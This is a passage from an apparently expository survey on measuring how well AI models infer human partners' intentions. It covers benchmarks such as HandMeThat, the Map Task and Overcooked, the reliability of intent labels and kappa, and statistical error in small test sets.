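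The benchmark has four levels. At Level 1 the request is unambiguous, so the robot only has to plan how to fetch the object. At Level 2 it also has to use the person's earlier actions. At Level 3 the robot must reason about why the person chose their words. For example, someone who wanted the only coat in the room would probably just ask for the coat, so "that from the sofa" more likely means one of several books. At Level 4, several objects fit everything the robot knows, and it can only guess what people tend to prefer.

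Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, built FISER, a system that works out what the person wants before choosing what to do. The score is the share of requests the robot completes in a single attempt. This is closer to a team outcome, though for a very short interaction. It doesn't measure prediction of the person's next action, because the person has stopped and the robot is choosing its own action.

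FISER is a small neural network of about five million parameters. Its first six layers take the scene, the person's actions and the request as input and predict the robot's sub-task, such as handing over a particular book. The network then replaces the ambiguous request with this sub-task, and three more layers choose the robot's actions. An optional earlier stage, after three layers, predicts the part of the person's plan that needs help, in a form like "for all, book, inside, box", and replaces the record of the person's actions with that prediction. These intents are categories, so this part of the study does not test verbalised intent.

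Wan and colleagues compared FISER with a similar network that predicts the robot's actions directly from the inputs. They also tested GPT-4 Turbo with four prompts, each adding to the one before. All figures in the table are percentages of requests completed.

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct network | 77.7 | 55.3 | 36.3 | 38.3 |
| FISER, trained as one network | 74.3 | 73.7 | 47.3 | 41.3 |
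| FISER, trained in two parts | 89.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| FISER in two parts, with plan stage | 72.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain prompt | 72 | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| Adding hints, a list of goals and an example | 82 | 25 | 13 | 9 |
| Adding a question about the wanted object | 80 | 36 | 18 | 17 |
| Adding a question about the person's plan | 77 | 34 | 17 | 20 |
| People | 100 | 80 | 40 | 30 |

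Trained in two parts, FISER completed an average of 64.5% of requests, compared with 51.9% for the direct network. But it gained 11 points at Level 1, where there is no hidden intent to infer, so some of its advantage must come from dividing up the problem or from the training. The version trained as one network is better evidence of whether inferring intent helps. It scored three points lower than the direct network at Level 1, but 18 points higher at Level 2 and 11 points higher at Level 3, as one would expect if inferring the intent helped with ambiguity.

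Extra training labels could also explain the gap. Every FISER training example was labelled with the correct sub-task, while the direct network's examples were labelled only with the correct actions. Wan and colleagues didn't test this explanation by training a network to predict both sub-tasks and actions without passing the sub-task predictions to the action layers. But they gave both systems the same request and history, so extra information at test time can't explain the gap.

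The plan stage raised success from 42.7% to 51.0% at Level 4, made no difference at Levels 2 and 3, and reduced success from 89.0% to 72.0% at Level 1. Wan and colleagues suggest that simple requests don't require knowing the person's larger goal, so predicting it uses up capacity that the network needs for planning. Another likely cause is that the stage discards the person's actions and keeps only its guess about the plan, which was right 74% of the time at Level 1. When a request is unambiguous, that guess adds little and can easily mislead the next step, picking the wanted object, where accuracy fell from 93.4% to 82.4%.

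At Level 3, FISER without the plan stage identified the right object 76.5% of the time but completed only 52.3% of the requests. Reporting only the first figure would make the robot look much more useful than it was.

FISER did better than people at Levels 3 and 4, but this result calls for caution because FISER had trained on many scenes built from the same 25 types of goal. It could therefore learn which objects the benchmark tends to count as wanted. GPT-4 Turbo had to rely more on common sense, which didn't always match the benchmark's goals. For someone making soup, it fetched a radish because some soups contain radish, but the benchmark's goals don't link the two. Errors like this partly reflect different assumptions about what people want.

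### What prompting adds, and what later models do

The GPT-4 Turbo results are a cleaner test in one respect, because nobody trained the model on thousands of labeled sub-tasks. When the prompt included the list of goals and a worked example, asking the model which object the person wanted raised success by 11 points at Level 2, five at Level 3 and eight at Level 4, but lowered it by two points at Level 1. Also asking about the person's plan made little difference.

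However, the same prompt included an instruction to think step by step and a worked answer in which the object was inferred from the person's actions. Wan and colleagues didn't test a prompt that called for reasoning of similar length without identifying the object. They call the intent-mediated prompt "chain of thought", whereas Chen and colleagues use that term for the alternative to a predicted mental model. A gain over a direct prompt on HandMeThat therefore doesn't conflict with the near-tie in the Map Task.

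GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, so these scores don't show what current models can do. Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *CEMIR vs. FISER*, tested newer models with the FISER prompting method on 400 HandMeThat requests, 100 at each level. GPT-5 completed 81.3% at Level 1, 18.0% at Level 2, 8.0% at Level 3 and 7.3% at Level 4. Its Level 2 score is half of what Wan and colleagues reported for GPT-4 Turbo. The two studies used different scenes and worked examples, so the lower score doesn't mean GPT-5 is worse at the task, but Levels 2 to 4 are clearly still hard for a newer model.

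Hosseynzadeh and colleagues compared FISER with CEMIR, a method that leaves out the questions about intent. In CEMIR, a separate language model describes the scene for each of the person's actions, and an image generator illustrates the description. Both are based only on the original text, so they add no new information about the person. GPT-5 completed 29.1% of requests with CEMIR and 28.7% with FISER. None of the 16 comparisons, covering four models at four levels, showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

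CEMIR is a rough control for extra text, and inferring the intent did no better than elaborating on the scene. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, scored slightly higher at every level with the written descriptions alone than with FISER, though these differences weren't significant either. But Hosseynzadeh and colleagues didn't include a plain prompt, so both methods might have helped by the same amount, or neither might have helped.

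### True intents and inferred ones

In the Map Task, oracle and inferred intents gave almost the same average accuracy, even though an oracle intent should be more useful. Near-perfect inference of mental models doesn't explain this, because in a separate test GPT-5.5 matched the Follower's own account of what drove the action only about 60% of the time.

The more likely reason is that the labels give little information about the next step. Someone labelled "executing an agreed-upon plan" might draw, send a message or erase a stray line. A model's own account can also include details that a category leaves out, such as which landmark the Guide is about to mention. This might explain why, for three of the four models, predicted Guide messages were closer to the real ones with the predicted mental model than with the annotated one, even though the annotation was closer to the truth about the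 person. The difference was 0.04 to 0.06 on the similarity score.

In HandMeThat, the intent almost determines the answer, and knowing it matters far more. Wan and colleagues used the person's true goal to remove irrelevant objects from the scene before giving it to GPT-4 Turbo. The success rate dropped steeply as they put those objects back. Even with only relevant objects, it stayed below 85% because the model still made mistakes in planning how to fetch things. This kind of oracle experiment separates failures caused by misreading the person from failures to act well on a correct reading.

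*Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) found that inferred reasons can also make predictions worse in consumer surveys. Respondents read about a product and explained their reaction, and a statistical model used their coded reasons to predict whether they would buy it. The respondents' own reasons gave the best predictions. Reasons that a language model invented for them often made predictions worse, because the language model repeated the product's selling points even when the respondent had rejected them. For example, one respondent doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect well enough, so the product's main selling point was a reason not to buy it.

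That study included a control that the Map Task experiments lack. It shuffled the real reasons among respondents, so the model still received plausible human reasons, but usually another respondent's. If another participant's mental model raised accuracy in the Map Task as much as the Follower's own, the gain would not come from understanding the Follower.

People's actual reasons are also rarely recorded outside experiments that pay them to annotate everything. *OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to record people shopping online and occasionally ask them to explain what they had just done. It collected 604 explanations for 28,904 actions, or about one for every 48.

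*Recon* (2026) addresses the shortage by having a language model write explanations after seeing what the person did. It keeps the explanations that best predict the person's behavior and uses them as examples when predicting other actions. The paper notes that a useful explanation need not be the person's real reasoning. Action accuracy can therefore improve when intent accuracy does not, or even when the explanations are false.

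### When language is the weak link

In *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior*, a language model predicted the next action correctly 16.8% of the time, compared with 38.6% for a specialized network. This seems to count against inferring intent in language. Both had seen the first half of an episode, a sequence of everyday actions such as opening a bottle or standing up, and had to choose among 81 possible actions. The researchers assembled the 15,002 episodes from separate video clips according to set rules, so nobody performed a whole episode.

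The specialized network also infers an intent before it predicts an action. It first predicts which of eight overall goals the episode serves, such as a morning routine, then rules out every action that can't belong to that goal. The language model also had to output the goal and got it right 30.1% of the time, against 77.5% for the network. Since both systems inferred an intent, the comparison tests whether ordinary language is a good medium for this task, not whether inferring the intent is a good idea.

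It isn't a strong test of language either. The language model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned it once. A table of the most common next action after each action was right 26.3% of the time, so the language model had failed to learn even that basic pattern. The actions also came from a closed list with fixed rules for combining them, so general knowledge about what people want was of little use.

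The same study gives mixed results on a better test of whether intents help. A direct sequence model, which never uses a predicted goal to choose actions, scored 38.6%, the same as the specialized network. The specialized network led only under looser scoring or when predicting further ahead. The right action was among its top five guesses 81.5% of the time, against 79.8% for the direct model, and its lead grew to seven points for the third action ahead. The specialized network reached 80.4% without the rules linking goals to actions, so part of its top-five lead comes from other differences between the networks.

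In these episodes, the next action depends heavily on the one before it, so knowing the goal adds little to the prediction. The goal should be more useful for predicting actions further ahead. On new combinations of goals and activities, the specialized network's goal accuracy fell to 53.9%, but its top-five accuracy for the next action barely changed. Different goals often allow the same next step, so getting the goal wrong had little effect on the prediction. A partner-prediction study that scores only the next step could therefore miss most of the benefit of knowing the intent.

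### What the recorded partner never gets to do

Comparisons on recorded data can show how much knowing a partner's intent helps predict their next action, and whether a model can infer that intent well enough to improve its predictions. They don't test what happens when an agent acts on those predictions, because the recorded partner has already acted and can't respond to the agent.

Suppose a program takes the Guide's place in the Map Task and infers that the Follower is about to erase a correct part of the route. The helpful response is to write "keep that part". A real Follower might then leave the line alone, ask why, or erase it anyway. The recording only shows that the Follower erased the line after the original Guide's message. This confirms the program's prediction but doesn't show whether its warning would have worked.

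Tests on recordings also don't show how mistakes build up. After a wrong prediction, the test continues from the next recorded moment, so the error doesn't affect what follows. In live play, an agent that misreads its partner may fetch the wrong item or block the way, and the partner has to respond. The pair can end up in situations that never occurred in the recorded games, where neither the intent labels nor the measured accuracy apply. HandMeThat lets the robot act, but the person has stopped working by then and doesn't react when it brings the wrong thing.

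## How reliable the intent labels are

A recording can show that a cook moved left but not that the cook wanted to plate the soup, so someone has to label the intent before anyone can check a guess against it. Researchers get these labels from the person who acted, outside annotators, later events in the game, a model partner's answers about its own aims, or a language model that reads the record. All five sources produce some wrong labels, which distort intent accuracy but don't affect action accuracy.

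### Asking the person who acted

In the Map Task study, Chen and colleagues questioned the players themselves, both during the session and after it. The platform interrupted play at three checkpoints, when the route was 25%, 50% and 75% drawn, to ask brief questions about the pair's goal, the partner's intent and the player's own reasoning. Players answered aloud, usually in 10 to 20 seconds. After the session, they annotated their actions, with a screenshot of each action and their nearest checkpoint answer as reminders. They explained their actions aloud and chose the other labels from multiple-choice lists.

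The actor knows things that nobody else can see but has to remember them correctly. Players took an average of about 60 actions each, and they knew how the session had ended before they began to annotate. Someone who drew a line on a hunch may later report "executing an agreed-upon plan" because the line turned out to be right. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both recall bias and rationalization after the fact.

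One check on the annotations compared 139 checkpoint answers with players' later explanations of their actions in the same stretch of the session. On a measure of similarity in meaning where identical texts score 1, players' checkpoint answers scored 0.43 against their own later explanations and 0.33 against other players' explanations from the same stage of the task. The later explanations therefore keep something specific to the player. This is weak evidence of accurate memory, though, because players could see their checkpoint answers while annotating, and people tend to reuse their own vocabulary anyway. Hiding the checkpoint answers from some players would have made the check more convincing. The check also covers only the spoken explanations, not the multiple-choice labels.

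The "partner intent" label has a further problem, which better memory wouldn't fix. The question was "At this moment, I thought my partner:", so the answer records one player's belief about the other. If the Guide chooses "Understood the situation" while the Follower is lost, the label accurately records the Guide's mistaken belief. A model that predicts this label well has learned what Guides believe about Followers. Both players annotated the same session, so a researcher could compare the Guide's answer with the Follower's own report from about the same time to see how often they conflict.

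### Asking outside annotators

Several outsiders can label the same moment, which lets a researcher measure how well they agree. The raw percentage is misleading when one label is much more common than the rest, because annotators who hardly look at the recording will still agree most of the time. *Kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

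Suppose two annotators agree on 80% of moments, and each labels 65% of them "plate the soup" and 35% "add an onion". If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545 of the moments. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.545)/(1 − 0.545) = 0.56, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa compares two sets of labels, and Fleiss's kappa handles more than two.

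Chen and colleagues report a high kappa for a different label, the *grounding act*, which describes what an action does for the pair's shared understanding, such as acknowledging a message or repairing a mistake. Three annotators coded 180 randomly chosen actions, with a kappa of 0.81. GPT-5.5 then coded 172 of these actions, leaving out eight that served as examples in its prompt, and reached 0.76 against the human labels. This agreement doesn't validate the partner-intent labels. An annotator can usually identify a grounding act from the conversation, but it is much harder to see whether the Guide privately thought that the Follower had understood. Each partner-intent label comes from one player, so there is no second annotator to compare it with.

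The players' labels have some indirect support. Players reported being out of step with their partner more often around repairs and less often around acknowledgements, as one would expect if the labels were broadly right. This is only weak evidence that any single label is correct.

In *INTERINTENT* (Liu, Anand and colleagues, 2024), language models played *Avalon*, a game in which three loyal players try to complete quests and two evil players try to sabotage them without being found out. Before speaking, each model chose two or three intentions from a list of about 30, such as defending itself against an accusation. Five master's students, serving as outside annotators, then judged whether each choice was reasonable and whether the model's private reasoning and speech followed it. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.69 on whether the choice was reasonable, 0.54 on the private reasoning and 0.49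 on the speech.

All three figures measure the quality of intentions that the annotators already knew. In the same study, three students also tried to infer players' unknown intentions from the game record and what the players said. Their F1 score, which penalizes both missed intentions and wrong guesses, was 61 out of 100 for GPT-3.5 players and 65 for GPT-4 players. When GPT-4 did the same task, it scored 46 and 47. Outsiders tend to assume the intention that a behavior usually signals, and some *Avalon* players try to exploit that. A cook in a shared kitchen has no such motive, so outsiders should do better there.

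Students were sometimes marked wrong even though they had read a speech correctly, because the speech didn't follow the intention the model had chosen. For example, a model could choose to question the team leader and then give a speech about something else. The annotators rated only 47.5% of GPT-3.5's responses and 64.8% of GPT-4's as good at following the chosen intention.

The kappas also depend on how Liu and colleagues grouped the scores. Annotators rated how well a model followed its intention on a scale from 1 to 5, and the kappas of 0.54 and 0.49 come from treating 4 and 5 as good and the rest as bad. Counting only 5 as good lowers them to 0.45 and 0.42. Splitting the scale between 2 and 3 gave low agreement, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the lowest scores being rare. When one category is rare, even a few disagreements about it change kappa a lot.

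### Reading the intent from later events

Ni and colleagues use a program to label intents in Overcooked without asking anyone. It looks ahead in the recording to the next time the cook uses the "interact" button and gives that event's name to every step leading up to it. If a cook walks four squares and picks up a plate, all four steps get the label "plate pickup from pile". There are 11 kinds of event, and separating each kind by location, with up to four locations per kind, gives 44 labels.

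These labels take little effort to produce and are perfectly repeatable, but Ni and colleagues state that they assume cooks never change their minds on the way and never press the button by mistake. Suppose a cook sets off for a plate, sees the partner take one, and turns back for an onion. The program labels the whole walk "onion pickup", including the steps towards the plates, so a predictor that correctly inferred the cook's first plan is marked wrong on those steps.

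The "intent" label is the partner's next interaction, which is a later action except on the step where the cook presses the button, when it is the current one. High intent accuracy therefore shows that a model can predict the next interaction. This is useful to a teammate, but it is still action prediction over a longer stretch, so comparing it with accuracy on single moves compares two forecasting horizons. The labels also split longer aims into separate steps. A cook who wants to plate and deliver the soup goes through "pick up a plate", "pick up the soup" and "deliver" without any change of purpose.

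Ni and colleagues repeated their experiment with 11 labels, with 6, and with the six basic moves instead of intentions. A predictor's accuracy would normally change a good deal with the length and type of the label list. The teams' average scores were similar in all four versions, though somewhat better with intentions than with moves, and better with longer lists than with shorter ones.

### Asking a model partner what it wants

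If the partner is a language model, a researcher can get intent labels by prompting it. Sivakumaran and colleagues did this for the partner's beliefs and desires, but took the action labels from what it actually did. The model's answer may not describe what produced the action. It may make up a sensible aim only because the question calls for one, and a differently worded question might get a different answer.

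A second problem arises when the predictor and the partner are copies of the same model, as they were when Sivakumaran and colleagues trained their agent. The predictor can then score well by giving the answer it would give about itself in the partner's place. This would work less well with a human partner or a model from another family.

*Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) trained pairs of language models to play noughts and crosses, a small poker game and a small version of the cooperative card game *Hanabi*. Before each move, a model wrote down its own intent, so no separate question about it was needed. The model also wrote what it thought the other player had been trying to do, what move it thought the other player expected from it, and what it predicted the other player would do next. Training rewarded a model when its guesses matched what the other player had written or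 done.

Unlike a remembered intent, a written one is at least fixed before the outcome is known. But two descriptions of the same intent rarely use the same words, so matching them requires judgment. He et al. used the untrained base model to score each match from 0 to 1. They instructed it to give a prediction that "captures some aspects but misses key points" a score between 0.3 and 0.6.

He and colleagues checked the judge by having several other models score a selection of pairs, and the paper prints one example. The prediction was "Prevent opponent's diagonal" and the actual intent was "placing X in (0,2) to block diagonal". Six models, including the judge, gave this pair scores from 0.85 to 1.00. He and colleagues describe the scores as highly consistent, but this example is an easy match. It doesn't show whether the judge would score a mismatch low, or whether it gives credit to a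 vague guess like "block the opponent", which would fit a large share of the moves in noughts and crosses. Comparing the judge's scores with people's scores for plausible but wrong guesses would be more informative.

The effect on play suggests that the score is informative but shouldn't be weighted too heavily in training. In the card game, where the maximum return is 4, He and colleagues got a final return of 2.15 with a weight of 0.1, 2.37 with 0.2 and 1.81 with 0.3. At 0.3, the return rose to 2.32 before falling. They suggest that too much pressure to match the other player's immediate reasoning hurts the long-term aim of winning points.

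### Using a language model as the annotator

Language models can also label records that are too numerous for people to read. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, used Gemini 3 Flash to label 7,167 messages, notes and reasoning traces that two other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4, wrote during a cooperative survival game. One label recorded whether the text inferred what a teammate wanted, believed or would do next. Another recorded whether it mentioned something a teammate had promised to do.

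To check consistency, Gemini 3 Flash coded 717 of the items a second time. The two passes agreed on 89.0% of items for teammates' intentions and 95.1% for promises. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was higher for intentions (0.75) than for promises (0.66). Promises turned up in only about 8% of the items, so two passes assigning them at random at that rate would have agreed about 85% of the time.

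Tessera and colleagues point out that this measures one annotator's consistency, not its agreement with people. A model that mislabels a certain kind of sentence will probably mislabel it the same way twice. The code also records only whether a text attributes an intention to a teammate, so a text that attributes the wrong intention still counts.

### What random mistakes do to a score

Suppose there are $k$ possible intents and that a fraction $e$ of the labels are wrong, with the mistakes spread evenly over the other options. A prediction then counts as correct in two situations: when it is right and so is the label, or when both are wrong in the same way. If the predictor's true accuracy is $a$, its measured accuracy is

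$$a(1-e) + \frac{(1-a)\,e}{k-1}.$$

With five intents and 20% of labels wrong, a predictor with a true accuracy of 0.9 scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725. One with a true accuracy of 0.7 scores 0.575, and a perfect predictor scores 0.80. The gap between the two imperfect predictors shrinks from 20 points to 15, but the better one still scores higher.

Random mistakes in the intent labels also bias a comparison between accuracy on intents and accuracy on actions. A model that is right 80% of the time about both would score 0.65 on intents and 0.80 on actions, because the game log records actions without error.

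Label errors distort an estimate of how much a wrong intent lowers action accuracy even more, if a researcher makes that estimate by splitting action predictions according to whether the inferred intent matched the label. The system in the earlier example has 80% intent accuracy, and its action accuracy is 70% after a right intent and 20% after a wrong one. With the same noisy labels, 35% of its intents would be counted as wrong, but in nearly half of those cases the system was right and the label was wrong. Measured action accuracy after a "wrong" intent would then be 43% instead of 20%, and a researcher would conclude that wrong intents do little harm, largely because of the label errors.

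If two annotators make independent mistakes, we can estimate $e$ from how often they agree. If each is wrong 20% of the time and there are five equally common intents, they would agree on 65% of moments, for a kappa of 0.56. Annotators who share a misconception will agree more often than that, so kappa can be high even when the error rate is high.

### How systematic mistakes create or reverse a gap

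The formula fails when labeling mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose the plates and the onions are in the same corner, and an annotator assumes that every cook who walks there wants a plate. Out of 100 moments, 20 are onion trips that the annotator labels as plate trips. One predictor is right about 80 moments, including all 20 onion trips. Another is right about 70 and makes the annotator's mistake on the onion trips. Scored against the annotator's labels, the first predictor gets 60 and the second gets 90, so the worse predictor scores 30 points higher. The same labels could also show a gap between two predictors that were each right about 80 moments.

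Intent labels are most likely to be biased toward a predictor when the labels and predictions come from similar sources. A language model that annotates a recording may favor the explanation a related model would give, and the intent-mediated predictor being tested may be such a model. Tessera and colleagues found that Gemini's notes attributed intentions to teammates in 28.4% of cases and Gemma's in 20.1%. They hid the models' names from the annotator but couldn't hide their writing styles, and the annotator was itself a Gemini model. If it detects attributions of intent more easily in prose like its own, part of the difference comes from the annotator. Coding the items twice with the same model can't reveal this bias, but having people code a sample could.

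### Why intent and action scores aren't comparable as they stand

When the Guide could see the drawing, GPT-5.5 matched 75% of the Follower's partner-intent labels but predicted only 56% of the Follower's action types. This gap doesn't establish that the model understands intents better than actions, because a model that always gave the most common answer would also do far better on intents. In these sessions, "understood and aligned" makes up 71% of the partner-intent labels (about 65% across the test sessions), while the most common action type, sending a message, makes up perhaps 45% of the Follower's actions.

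Across both roles and conditions, partner-intent accuracy ranged from 0.34 to 0.84. Every model inferred Followers' intent more accurately than Guides'. Chen and colleagues suggest that Guides do more planning and monitoring that doesn't show in the history. The difference could also come from how often each role chose each label, but readers can't check this because the paper reports label shares only for both roles together and gives no majority baseline for either. For example, if Followers chose "understood and aligned" 80% of the time when the Guide could see the drawing, Guides would have chosen it about 51% of the time, given the overall share of 71%. Always guessing that label would then score 0.80 on Followers, higher than any of the four prompted models.

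The published figures allow a rough comparison for the two roles combined. The table below assumes that each role wrote half of the messages, and averages each model's accuracy on Guides and Followers, weighted by their number of actions. Figures before the slash are for pairs in which the Guide could see the drawing, and figures after it are for the other pairs.

| Model | Partner intent | What drove the action |
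|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 0.71 / 0.60 | 0.47 / 0.36 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.68 / 0.59 | 0.48 / 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.45 / 0.47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.47 / 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.53 / 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-30B | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.48 |

On partner intent, no model beat a constant guess when the Guide could see the drawing. When the Guide couldn't see it, the four prompted models ranged from one point below the constant guess to four points above. These comparisons are estimates, and the label shares weight each session equally while the accuracies probably weight each action equally, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, there is hardly any evidence that the prompted models inferred what players thought of their partners.

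Chen and colleagues conclude that a player's own reasons are the hardest part of the mental model to predict. Raw accuracy is lowest for own reasons, but so is the baseline. When the Guide couldn't see the drawing, the prompted models beat a constant guess by 11 to 16 points on own reasons, a much larger margin than on partner intent.

Even the majority baseline may be too easy to beat. For this test, the models received the player's earlier annotations, which a deployed system would never have, as well as the history of actions. Someone who is carrying out a plan is often still carrying it out one action later, so repeating the player's last label might score well. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B may have learned to do roughly that. When it predicted a Follower's explanation in the condition with a visible drawing, its word overlap with the real one was 0.68, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for the prompted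 models. A model seems unlikely to predict someone's spoken words so closely unless players often repeated themselves and the model copied them. Comparing the model with a baseline that repeats the last label would show how much of its accuracy comes from copying.

Intents are also easier to score well on because they last longer than single actions. A cook may spend ten steps on one intent, so a model that identifies it once and repeats that answer is correct ten times. It would have to predict ten separate moves correctly to score as well on actions. Scoring intents only when they change would remove this advantage and probably give a much lower intent accuracy.

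### Better ways to score

The simplest improvement is to give both questions the same number of options and choose test moments so that each option is correct equally often. Sivakumaran and colleagues do part of this by using six-option questions for beliefs, desires and actions. The questions can still differ in difficulty, because some wrong options are easier to rule out than others.

When the labels have to stay uneven, a researcher can report the share of the possible improvement over the majority baseline that a model achieves: (accuracy − baseline)/(1 − baseline). For GPT-5.5 with the drawing visible, this share is about 0.20 on the Follower's action types and negative on partner intent for the two roles combined, so the apparent advantage for intents disappears.

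Having several people label each moment lets researchers estimate the labels' error rate and a realistic maximum score for a model. GPT-4's F1 score of 47 in *Avalon* looks less poor beside the students' 65 than beside a perfect 100. Only the actor can report what they were thinking, but a researcher can ask them again a week later, or ask outsiders to label the same moments and check where the labels differ.

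Some disagreement is also informative. If three of five annotators think a cook wants a plate and two think an onion, the movement may be ambiguous, and a majority vote would hide that. Researchers can instead score a model's probabilities against all five answers. A standard penalty is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each annotator's answer. A model that gives the plate 60% and the onion 40% gets a penalty of 0.67, while one that gives them 99% and 1% gets 1.85, although a majority vote would mark both as correct. This matters for an agent that plans around its partner, because with the first model's forecast it would have reason to keep both options open.

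## What small held-out sets can support

Even with perfect labels, accuracy depends on which moments are in the held-out set, the data kept only for testing. The Map Task test used six sessions, and other studies use a few dozen scenarios. Accuracy on another set of the same size could easily differ by as much as the gaps these studies report.

### The error of one accuracy figure

If a predictor gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent items right, the standard error of its accuracy is

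$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of an accuracy score is roughly how far the score tends to be from the accuracy the predictor would have on an unlimited supply of similar items. For a measured accuracy p on n items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, justifies this formula by treating the test questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. A predictor that gets 60 of 100 items right has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, and a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either side) runs from about 50% to 70%. With the same accuracy on 20 items, the standard error is 11 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

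The interval relies on a normal approximation, which works poorly for small sets. If a predictor gets all 20 items right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval contains only 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated results with known true accuracy. With 100 items, the "95%" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower for smaller sets. They recommend Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones, which are just as easy to calculate. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

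### Comparing two predictors on the same items

Suppose an intent-mediated predictor and a direct one both answer the same 100 items. Both are right on 42, the intent route alone is right on 18, the direct route alone is right on 8, and both are wrong on 32. Their accuracies are 60% and 50%. If they had answered separate sets of 100 items, the standard error of the ten-point gap would be 7.0 points. Using the same items reduces it, because an item that is easy or hard for both no longer adds noise. With $b$ items that only the intent route gets right and $c$ that only the direct route gets right, the standard error is

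$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{18 + 8 - 1}}{100} = 0.05,$$

or 5.0 points. Miller calls this a "free" improvement, since it requires no new data. Researchers do need to keep the result for each item, because two accuracies alone don't reveal $b$ and $c$.

McNemar's test compares the two predictors using only the 26 items where one is right and the other wrong. If the predictors were equally good, each of those items would be equally likely to favor either one. The p-value is the probability that 26 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 8, in either direction. Here it is 0.076, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Equally good predictors would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 13.

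A common shortcut is to replace the coin-toss calculation with a normal approximation, which gives 0.0499 for the same data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a real comparison of two language models with a p-value of 0.049 by the approximation and 0.054 by the exact test. When the conclusion depends on which method is used, the evidence is borderline.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the smallest gap a test can reliably detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 0.05 level, the true gap has to be at least $2.8\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of items and $d$ is the share on which exactly one predictor is right. With 100 items and $d = 0.26$, that is 14 points. The exact test would miss a true ten-point gap more often than it detected it. When exactly one predictor is right on 26 of the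 100 items, a result is significant only if those items split at least 19 to 7, a gap of 12 points. So if the true gap is five points, any significant result will show a gap more than twice that size.

Smaller gaps need far larger test sets. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference would take about 970 independent questions under fairly typical assumptions, and nearly 2,300 if the two systems disagreed on 26% of questions. Results for small subgroups are weaker still. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has only about 26 test items per language. If two systems disagreed on a quarter of them, the gap would have to be 34 points to be detectable at the stricter 0.01 level, so the paper doesn't rank systems within a language.

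### Seventeen right answers against ten

Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, tested an agent called Tomcat on 20 scenarios in a game of doors, keys and gems, adapted from the one that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used. A simulated person, the principal, wants one of several gems, walks part of the way towards it and gives a single instruction. Tomcat must work out which gem the principal wants, then fetch keys or unlock doors. Eight of the instructions are clear, six leave out something necessary, and six are ambiguous.

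In one scenario, the principal heads for a blue key and says, "Can you go get the red key?" There are two red keys, one behind a locked blue door. The principal needs the blue key for that door and a red key for another door, so Tomcat should fetch the red key that is within reach. People found this the hardest of the 20 scenarios, and only 56% identified the intent.

Saad and colleagues tried two prompts on three language models. The "commonsense" prompt explains the game and works through two problems, showing their grids. The other prompt leaves out those grids but adds seven worked examples with step-by-step reasoning and some rules, including an instruction to infer the desired gem. For comparison, 52 students took Tomcat's role in ten scenarios each and were given nearly the same information as the commonsense prompt.

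Besides intent accuracy, Saad and colleagues measured *action optimality*, the share of the agent's own actions that were the best available. It doesn't measure how accurately Tomcat predicts the principal's next move. Whole-plan accuracy comes closer to measuring that, because plans also include the principal's later steps. A plan counts as correct only if the entire sequence is right. All figures in the table are percentages.

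| Agent | Intent accuracy | Action optimality | Whole plans right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, commonsense prompt | 50 | 55.0 | 25 |
| GPT-4o, worked examples | 85 | 92.5 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-R1, commonsense prompt | 60 | 73.5 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1, worked examples | 80 | 73.5 | 70 |
| Gemma-3-27B, commonsense prompt | 5 | 30.4 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B, worked examples | 30 | 51.3 | 30 |
| People | 80.4 | 86.2 | 71.2 |

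GPT-4o's intent accuracy rose from 50% to 85%, or from 10 of 20 scenarios to 17, which Saad and colleagues describe as a 70% improvement. The paper doesn't report the paired counts, but its exact p-value of 0.039 fits only one possibility, in which the worked examples corrected eight answers and made one wrong. DeepSeek-R1's p-value of 0.125 means that they corrected four and made none wrong. That isn't significant, because if the examples had no effect, four changes would still all go in the same direction one time in eight. Gemma's "500%" improvement is a rise from one scenario to six, with a p-value of 0.063.

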